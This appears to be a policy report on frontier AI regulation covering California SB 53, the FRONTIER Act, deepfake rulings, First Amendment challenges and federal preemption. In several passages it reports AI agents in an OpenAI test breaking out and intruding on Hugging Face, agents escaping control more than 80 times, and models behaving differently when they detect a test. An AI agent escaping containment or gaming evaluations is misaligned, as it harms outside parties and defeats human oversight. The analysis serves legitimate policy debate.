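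Reports of earlier incidents might have been more useful. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. At least one incident in the complaint, involving Australian government websites, dates from June. If officials had heard of it at the time, they could have asked how OpenAI was isolating its tests. But the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the break-in. Because a reporting duty reveals only what a developer notices, this allegation supports giving verifiers their own access.

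Such verifiers would take a long time to arrive. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, the government would have until the end of that year to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain a verifier, so their deadline would probably fall in 2029. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

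Drafters can easily miss unreleased models, as a narrower federal bill does. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

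Utah's HB 286 was closer to the state laws. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. It also required child-protection plans for popular chatbots that minors might use. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. Broadband Breakfast reports that a White House letter dated 12 February 2026 called it "unfixable", and it later died in the Senate. Fiefia had combined the frontier duties with child safety, one of the most popular causes in AI policy, but the White House still opposed the bill, even though his own party held it.

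The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No regulator can penalise a company that ignores the accord.

The table compares these measures with one deepfake law and one energy-reporting law.

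| Measure | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images; platforms | Publication or a threat; for platforms, a valid complaint | Mostly after |
| EU data-centre reporting regulation | Operators of data centres of 500 kW or more | A calendar year of operation | Regardless of harm |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Training or releasing a frontier model; an incident | Framework and model reports before; incident reports after |
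| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit | As in California, with audits before |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Reaching the threshold or designation; an incident | Testing and mitigation before; incident reports after |
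| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | Training, release or internal use; an incident; a finding of imminent risk | Frameworks, verification and emergency orders before; incident reports after |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Developing a frontier model or popular chatbot; an incident | Safety plans before; incident reports after |
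| White House accord (voluntary) | Nobody in law; six companies signed | The companies' own promise | Controls and audits before |

### Thresholds that go out of date

Compute thresholds become less accurate over time in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers of unremarkable models exceed them. As training methods improve, a dangerous ability may take less compute to produce. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 2 × 10^25 in three years. Its developer would then fall outside every American frontier law, even though the model would be just as capable.

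The FRONTIER Act addresses only one of these problems. It requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds every two years and set them to capture the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but it allows only increases. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass another law to lower them. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold is a better answer, though officials must learn about those models some other way.

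Supporters reply that officials use a threshold only to decide where to look first, and that new abilities tend to appear first in the models with the most compute. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Representative Scott Franklin presents the focus on a "handful of companies" as an advantage because start-ups avoid the paperwork. This defence is good while only the largest companies have a dangerous ability, but it weakens as others reproduce the ability cheaply. By then, Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to the bill's successors.

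### Disclosure or licensing

Under SB 53, a company chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions, so it could write an undemanding framework, follow it and break no rule. An audit like the one in Illinois would usefully confirm that the company had followed its framework, but it would not make the framework more demanding.

Some critics therefore want the government to test models before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a compulsory programme in the Department of Energy for developers above a compute threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Even compulsory testing may not amount to a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which a federal centre would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block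 it. A developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the rule would depend on the centre having enough staff to finish on time. Pre-release testing would also have come too late for the July break-in, unless it covered the company's own experiments.

Industry has the opposite objection. When Obernolte and Trahan circulated an earlier draft in June, one critic complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the same draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

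The strongest argument against licensing is that regulators can't yet define a passing standard for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or to evade control. A wrong standard might block harmless models or certify dangerous ones. Disclosure gives regulators frameworks to compare and incidents to study, which is a reason to start with it but not to stop there. The argument also depends on officials learning of the incidents worth studying, and California's definition of a reportable incident excluded the most instructive one of 2026.

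Definitions can also stay unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

### Enforcement so far

The frontier laws are almost untested in court. New York's and Illinois's are not yet in force, and as of early December 2026 no state appears to have brought a case for violating California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

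The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken it with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had placed in its own "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The dispute at least shows that outsiders can use a published framework to compare a release with what the company said it would do. But only the attorney general can seek penalties, and there seems to have been no public decision on the complaint.

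The Hugging Face break-in produced a stronger response. California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

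California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering people with unsafe tests. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

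The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single breach.

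## The case for relying on existing law and waiting

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under general laws, not its frontier law. People who would rather wait than pass new AI laws can point to this case, although it is still undecided. They think both other camps legislate too soon, before anyone knows which harms AI will cause or which rules would prevent them. Nearly all of them would accept some new law, and one of the best known now supports duties on frontier developers.

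### Rules that are hard to undo

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, made the best-known version of the argument about lock-in. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and called AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. But he objected that "regulation invites path dependency". Once a rule exists, companies design products around it and agencies hire people to enforce it, so a mistake becomes hard to reverse.

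Ball's main example was open models, whose weights anyone can download. If a few AI companies became extraordinarily powerful, open models might be an important check on them. Open models might also prove too dangerous to allow, and Ball said he didn't know which. If a legislature worried about rogue AI passed a licensing law that only giant companies could satisfy, and concentrated power later proved to be the bigger danger, the law would have made that danger worse. He therefore favoured small steps until people understood the technology and its economics better.

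Even then he made exceptions. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later. By then he had been impressed by "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. SB 53 was also a much milder bill, so it is hard to tell how far his view of the risk had changed. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The spending tests in the FRONTIER Act resemble this approach, though the bill also keeps a compute threshold.

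By June 2026 Ball had gone further, writing in *What Should Be Done*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that Congress should turn the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. He also wanted government-licensed private auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks and how they use AI to build more AI. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it with some protection from lawsuits. He said the draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had just circulated was very close to his plan. But Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* noted that under the draft nobody could force a developer to follow its auditors' advice.

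Ball is more critical of some narrow laws. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he welcomes the three states' similar transparency rules and thinks the real problem of conflicting state laws lies in measures such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services. He would begin with light duties on frontier developers, which nearly reverses the strategy of starting with narrow laws.

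Ball also has a stake in the matter. He announced in June that he was joining OpenAI to lead its Strategic Futures team (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). He says the proposal is his own and that he began writing about private auditors 18 months earlier. He is also affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes such auditors.

The best reply to the lock-in argument is that waiting also locks in arrangements, because officials without a suitable law use whatever powers they have. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic said that to comply it had to switch them off for every customer. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. *Regulating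 AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

Ball himself wrote that an executive order on supposedly voluntary testing had in practice created a licensing system, and that even the administration didn't know how a company could pass. This was the kind of poor arrangement he had warned about, and it arose without legislation. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that officials often partly reverse such moves, but that "something usually sticks".

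Companies also make commitments while lawmakers wait. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. A company with commitments of that size has a strong reason to fight any later law that would slow it down.

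Lock-in is still a real danger, but these replies suggest that legislators should respond to it by passing laws they can easily revise, such as a reporting duty with an expiry date, because passing nothing carries the same danger.

### Elevators and the urge to legislate

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, defends general law over special rules for new technologies. He argues that inventions tend to provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation. In his view, the special rules go out of date and often favour large companies, while the old law of negligence, fraud and contract would have been adequate. He finds this pattern in the Catholic Church's controls on printing and the American panic over comic books in the 1950s, but his most useful case is the elevator.

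Early hoists carried freight, and people distrusted them because ropes frayed and snapped. Elisha Otis, a mechanic, designed a brake that caught on notched guide rails if the rope failed. At an exhibition in New York in 1854, he stood on a raised platform and had an assistant cut the rope. The platform dropped a few inches and stopped. Three years later, a New York department store installed the first passenger elevator, then removed it because customers preferred the stairs. Hotel guests were more willing to try one because they had luggage to carry.

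When elevators injured people, judges mostly applied the law they already had. Whoever built or ran an elevator had to take reasonable care, and following industry custom was not automatically enough. In 1880 a New York court declined to treat an elevator as a nuisance in itself. A specialist treatise on elevator law soon appeared and reached a second edition in 1905, but it set out ordinary legal principles.

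Legislatures added special rules anyway. Many states banned anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, or about 2.3 miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators in 1901, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. In 1919 New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning and required employers to give them seats. Some women complained that the real purpose was to keep the jobs for men.

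Dickinson presents this as a cautionary tale, and some of the statutes were plainly silly. But others required safety clutches and automatic doors, and he gives no accident figures to show that these did no good. General law also took decades to adapt to dangerous machines, which counts against him. In one of his own cases, from 1895, a Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the company. Courts later removed that barrier, but strict liability for defective products, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, became established only in the mid-twentieth century.

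His evidence that special rules protect large companies is more recent. Mississippi requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, which is also small, said it didn't have the means to comply.

### How far old law stretches

Dickinson's clearest AI example is defamation. ChatGPT generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, and the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over output from its Llama model that linked him to the 2021 Capitol riot. Liability for defamation depends on whether someone published a false statement through carelessness, or kept publishing it after learning that it was false, regardless of who or what composed it. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as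 "Get it in rear".

Accidents are harder, as Dickinson concedes. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to say which design decision caused the crash. Courts could leave the loss to the victim's insurance or make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. They could also presume carelessness in the kinds of accident that rarely happen without it, as an English court did in 1863 after a barrel fell from a flour dealer's window onto a pedestrian.

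The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed another test, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and machines doing the same task. Suppose humans drive 75% of miles and have four crashes per million miles, while machines drive the rest and have two. If the weights are shares of miles, the average is 3.5, so a self-driving car with three crashes per million miles would pass.

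General laws cover much of what narrow AI laws address. Someone who clones a voice to ask for money commits fraud, and someone who passes off a fake video as real may be liable for defamation. In Ohio, a utility regulator used its ordinary authority over electricity prices to set a tariff that makes data centres pay for most of the power they reserve.

The old law has gaps, though. A student who finds a fake nude of herself on a forum can sue the person who posted it, if she can identify him. She usually can't sue the forum, because Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields websites from most liability for what users post. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave her a way to get the picture removed. Dickinson says legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". A removal rule that covers both real and fake images comes reasonably close to that, so someone who shares his outlook could support it.

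The main weakness of general law for frontier AI is that most of it compensates people after they are hurt. Common Dreams points out that insurance and compensation funds depend on money being able to cover the harm. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $2 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the risk would therefore be worthwhile for the public but a bad investment for the company. Ball conceded to Wiblin that markets, insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with unlikely catastrophes.

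Courts can sometimes order a company to change its conduct before anyone is hurt, but California did not ask for such an order until four months after the break-in.

Relying on existing law does not guarantee restraint either. The June order against Anthropic used existing export controls. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want a new expert agency, use the term "regulatory debt" for the habit of stretching old statutes to fit new industries, because each improvised fix makes the next one harder.

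### Defences instead of restrictions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have less faith in liability than Dickinson does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say it is often unclear who caused a harm and that the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work. They would put more effort into resilience, which means preparing so that an accident or attack does less damage.

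"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Hospitals and other high-stakes users have good reason to adopt AI slowly. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If adoption is slow, governments have time to see problems and respond.

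Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore prefer policies that would help whether or not the pessimists are right.

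They think licences for powerful models fail this test. Many people already know how to train such models and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. Licensing would also leave more of the economy dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one would affect everyone who used it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would instead guard against bioweapons by restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which also works against terrorists who don't use AI.

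Their argument is still compatible with a fair amount of frontier law. They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical experts in government. Most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act consists of such measures. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is harder to classify, because it restricts models, but only temporarily and after a specific finding.

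To supporters of relying on existing law, a duty to remove deepfakes seems acceptable because it acts where the harm occurs. They would probably object to holding the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for every use of it, because they doubt that a developer can foresee them all. They also favour a more reliable electricity grid, partly because it would help AI spread, so they have little in common with people who want to stop data-centre construction.

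### What a slow response assumes

Resilience depends on defenders having time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated searches for software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers, and that limiting access to them would backfire unless that balance changed. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It first gave the model to a limited number of companies, which could then repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. This helped defenders, but it depended on temporarily restricting access, which Narayanan and Kapoor's essay generally discourages.

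The Hugging Face break-in fits their argument less well. They wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of research matters less, but the models in that test were unreleased. A defender of the essay could answer that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, as a resilient organisation should. That answer would be less reassuring if the target had been a hospital, or if the developer had been unable to shut its agents down. Stephen Casper, who studies AI governance at Harvard, told Mother Jones (*The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI*, 2026) that he knew of no public evidence that AI companies practise emergency shutdowns. A duty to hold shutdown drills would fit the resilience view.

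### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes. One sign would be attackers regularly exploiting AI-discovered flaws before defenders could fix them, even though both had the same models. Another would be more cases of unreleased models harming outsiders, particularly those who had taken sensible precautions. Someone persuaded by Dickinson would look to the courts for evidence. If judges kept accepting that an AI system had injured people but rejected their claims because they couldn't prove fault, or if victims won against companies that couldn't pay, general law would be failing to compensate the people it is meant to protect. Ball has already changed his position once because models improved faster than his earlier advice allowed for.

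Someone who wants to wait for such evidence needs a way to receive it, which is a strong reason to support incident reporting now, with a broader definition of an incident than SB 53's. The new Congress might be able to pass such a requirement. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports some signs, though not clear ones, that mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection could win enough votes in both parties to survive a veto.

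## Whether enforcement agencies and court rulings carry over to frontier AI

An incident report is useful only if someone in government understands it and knows what to ask next. People who want to begin with narrow laws expect the agencies that enforce those laws to train such officials, and expect judges to settle some of the legal questions. Enough has happened since 2024 to roughly check both expectations.

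### What the FTC had to build

The FTC needed few new resources to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule. It already ran a national database of consumer complaints, and its lawyers had decades of practice in suing companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, which is the basis for cases under the Act. It had also opened an Office of Technology in 2023, two years before the Act. For the removal rule, it set up a complaints website, published guidance for platforms and sent some warning letters.

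In May 2026 the agency called the issue a "top priority", according to Grande (2026). But it doesn't appear to have published how many people work on the issue or how many complaints it has received. Its 2026 budget request provided for about 1,100 staff in the whole agency, who also deal with mergers, privacy and telemarketing fraud.

Checking a takedown complaint takes some technical knowledge, such as how a platform matches copies of a file. But the main fact, whether the picture was still online after 48 hours, is easy to establish.

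Overseeing a frontier developer involves more judgement. A company's safety framework might promise extra safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" help to someone building a weapon. An official has to know which test would show meaningful help, and whether the company has worded the threshold so that no model will ever reach it.

Test results are just as easy to misread. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 30 attempts at a difficult hacking task. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail all 30 about 4% of the time, and an attacker who used it ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The official also needs to know whether the testers gave the model good tools, and whether it behaved differently because it had detected a test. When an incident is reported, the official needs to know other things too, such as whether other copies of the model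 are still running and which logs the company should preserve.

An FTC team could probably use its present skills to receive those reports, enforce the deadlines, demand documents and sue a developer that lied about its safeguards. That would be useful, but the FTC had most of those skills before it had a deepfake law to enforce. It would need different people to judge whether the safeguards were any good.

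### Where the frontier regulators came from

None of the agencies named in the frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois or the European Union grew out of a deepfake or energy law, which suggests that narrow laws are not leading to frontier regulators.

| Law | Who oversees developers | Background |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Disaster response; general law enforcement |
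| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Supervision of banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies; general law enforcement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency; attorney general | Disaster response and nuclear safety; general law enforcement |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Set up in 2024, largely to carry out the Act |
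| FRONTIER Act (bill) | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; federal and state attorneys general | New post; general law enforcement |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Set up by a 2024 law on chatbot disclosure |

Legislators seem to have preferred agencies used to handling emergencies or supervising large, secretive companies. New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. The Illinois agency absorbed the state's nuclear safety department in 2003. So expertise may well carry over from one law to another, as research on policy sequencing predicts, but in these cases it comes from banking, disasters and nuclear power.

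Published staffing figures are scarce. In May 2024 the European Commission said the AI Office would have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists, to cover the whole AI Act. The office deals with both the Act's rules on marking synthetic media and its duties on the most capable models. Because both came in the same Act, the office had no time to gain experience with one set of rules before taking on the other. The three American states do not appear to have published how many frontier specialists they employ.

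Utah comes closest to the predicted sequence, in which a narrow law creates an institution that later takes on frontier duties. Its 2024 law required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI, and it created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Two years later, legislator Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to send their incident reports to that office. But the 2024 law concerned chatbots rather than deepfakes or energy, and HB 286 failed. Keith reports that Fiefia plans to bring it back in the coming session.

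State attorneys general may also apply experience from deepfake cases to frontier AI. In January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI after people used its Grok model to make sexualised images of women and children, and then ordered the company to stop. He relied partly on a state law against deepfake pornography. Ten months later the same office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The office's lawyers may have learned from the first case how to get records from a frontier developer, but there is no public evidence that the same people worked on both cases, and the OpenAI complaint rests on general law.

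Such experience would matter more under the FRONTIER Act. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could seek penalties themselves, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. They would share that job with an Under Secretary in a newly created post, so the federal government would have to recruit most of the technical staff or borrow them from the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre. That centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which the government founded to study advanced models directly.

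Capable staff also need suitable powers. The Institute for Law & AI criticised a federal action against one AI company because officials had been caught by surprise and used powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind". Experience of enforcing a takedown law would not have given them suitable powers, because only a legislature could do that.

### What judges decided about election deepfakes

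The best-known deepfake ruling came in Kohls v. Bonta. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own record. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal and signed two election-deepfake laws that September. Kohls sued, and X and the video site Rumble later joined the challenge.

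One of the laws, AB 2839, banned the malicious distribution of deceptive AI-altered material about candidates, officials and voting in the 120 days before an election. "Malicious" meant knowing the material was false or recklessly ignoring whether it was. Anyone who received the material could sue. Parody was allowed if it was labelled, but the required type was so large that the label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video.

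Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled in August 2025 that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law restricted speech because of its content, so California had to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Mendez thought several would, including replies from other speakers and existing defamation law. AB 2839 also covered more than defamation law does, because it applied to material that was merely likely to harm a candidate. His 2024 order left one requirement in place, a spoken disclaimer on audio-only fakes, which he considered reasonable and not too burdensome.

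The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election posts. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 under Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites, without deciding whether the law also violated the First Amendment. A state can't avoid Section 230 by drafting its law more carefully, but Congress can create an exception. This helps explain why a federal removal rule is more secure than a state one.

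Minnesota's harsher election law makes it a crime to share a deepfake of a candidate without consent, during set periods before an election, to influence the result. A repeat offender can face up to five years in prison. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked a federal judge to block the law. The judge refused in January 2025 without settling the free-speech question. She found that Kohls's labelled parodies probably fell outside the law and that Franson had waited too long to sue.

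X then brought its own case, X Corp. v. Ellison, in April 2025. The company argues that the law is too vague, that it violates the First Amendment and that Section 230 overrides it. X also argues that platforms will delete borderline videos to avoid prosecution, and will remove a great deal of lawful political speech as a result.

A frontier regulator would learn little even from a complete victory for X. The California rulings hold that a state can't ban deceptive political material as broadly as California did and can't make platforms police users' election posts. They did not involve claims against a developer over what its model could do. The court also did not need to decide whether a model's output counts as speech when nobody has adopted it as their own, because a person had chosen to publish each video.

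These cases suggest that a frontier law will be safer in court if it avoids judging messages by their political content. A duty to test whether a model can break into a hospital's computers avoids this. An order to stop a company releasing a model's weights would be harder to defend, because some courts have treated computer code as protected speech since the encryption disputes of the 1990s. xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban may be a better guide here than the election cases.

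### Whether a published safety framework is compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, which matters for laws like SB 53 that require a developer to publish a safety framework.

Businesses get less protection when they describe what they sell. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised cases without legal fees to disclose that losing clients might still owe costs. A state can demand "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's own services if the rule has a reasonable purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California rule that made licensed pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortions. The notices described someone else's services, and abortion was a controversial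 subject.

When the lenient test doesn't apply, judges often use strict scrutiny. The state then has to prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would serve that interest, and most laws fail this test.

The closest precedent for a safety framework is probably X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a case about social media. California had required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that these reports were probably unconstitutional because they went beyond stating a company's terms of service and made it take a position on politically contested questions. California later agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

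A reporting requirement may be unconstitutional even if the reports stay confidential. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the same court considered a California law that required online services to assess in writing whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. Companies would have given the assessments to the attorney general, not the public. The court still found the requirement probably unconstitutional, because it made companies give opinions on which content was harmful and act as censors for the state.

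A developer could use both decisions to challenge SB 53. It could argue that "catastrophic risk" is a disputed idea, that a framework goes well beyond the terms of a sale, and that the state is forcing it to endorse one side of a scientific debate. Publishing a list of possible disasters might also damage the developer's reputation.

California would have good answers. A framework describes the developer's own product and procedures, and the company chooses the thresholds and draws its own conclusions. The state isn't asking for the company's opinion of anyone's politics, and nobody's posts are at risk. Many safety laws require companies to record hazards and report accidents, and the Supreme Court in NIFLA expressly left room for long-accepted health and safety warnings.

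California probably has the better argument, though no court appears to have ruled on the point. Requirements to report incidents and plain facts about a model, such as its intended uses, seem most likely to survive a legal challenge. A requirement to publish an assessment of the likelihood of a catastrophe seems least likely to survive. The outcome may also depend on how courts treat risk reports outside social media. In November 2025, while considering an appeal, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to publish their climate-related financial risks.

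A developer that won such a case might still have to test its models and protect their weights, provided the judge struck down only the duty to publish and the legislature had written the other duties as separate requirements.

These cases suggest that legislators should ask developers for procedures, results and events, and for as few opinions as possible. But the cases are about lawyers' advertisements, pregnancy clinics and social media. The deepfake rulings add little, mainly that a disclaimer must be short enough to leave room for the message.

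### The 2025 order and its exemptions

A state's experience with narrow AI laws is of little use if federal law stops it from regulating frontier AI. Congress has twice declined to impose a broad freeze on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, and that December House leaders gave up on adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to a coalition that included child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders.

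Days later, on 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also asked the Commerce Department to identify laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The administration adopted the compelled-speech argument before any court had accepted it against a frontier law.

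The order also asked White House advisers to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. They were not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre and computing infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The infrastructure exemption did not cover general permitting reforms.

These exemptions limited only the recommendation to Congress, not the task force or the funding threat. They also didn't mention deepfakes. A law on sexual images of children would count as child safety, but laws on fake nudes of adults or fake campaign videos had no express protection.

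The order also called for an FTC statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the agency voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft. Under the draft, a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's act on biased decision systems wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports. A court would probably have to settle the question, since a policy statement only sets out the agency's view. The FTC enforces the main federal deepfake law, but it is also helping the administration challenge state laws on other subjects, so a stronger FTC wouldn't necessarily mean stronger AI regulation.

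Colorado's case shows that lawsuits can pressure a state into weakening a law before any court rules. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and on 14 May the governor signed a milder replacement. The original act was narrow, but it put duties on developers as well as on the businesses that used their systems.

### From the March framework to Section 9(b)

In March 2026 the White House published its framework for a national AI law. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, writes that the framework would let states keep general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, as well as zoning rules for AI infrastructure and rules on their own use of AI. The White House also called for federal protection against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

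A Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, released two days earlier, would have restricted the states less. It would have displaced state laws only where they conflicted with the federal act, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, and it included the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that states could also have passed stronger protections.

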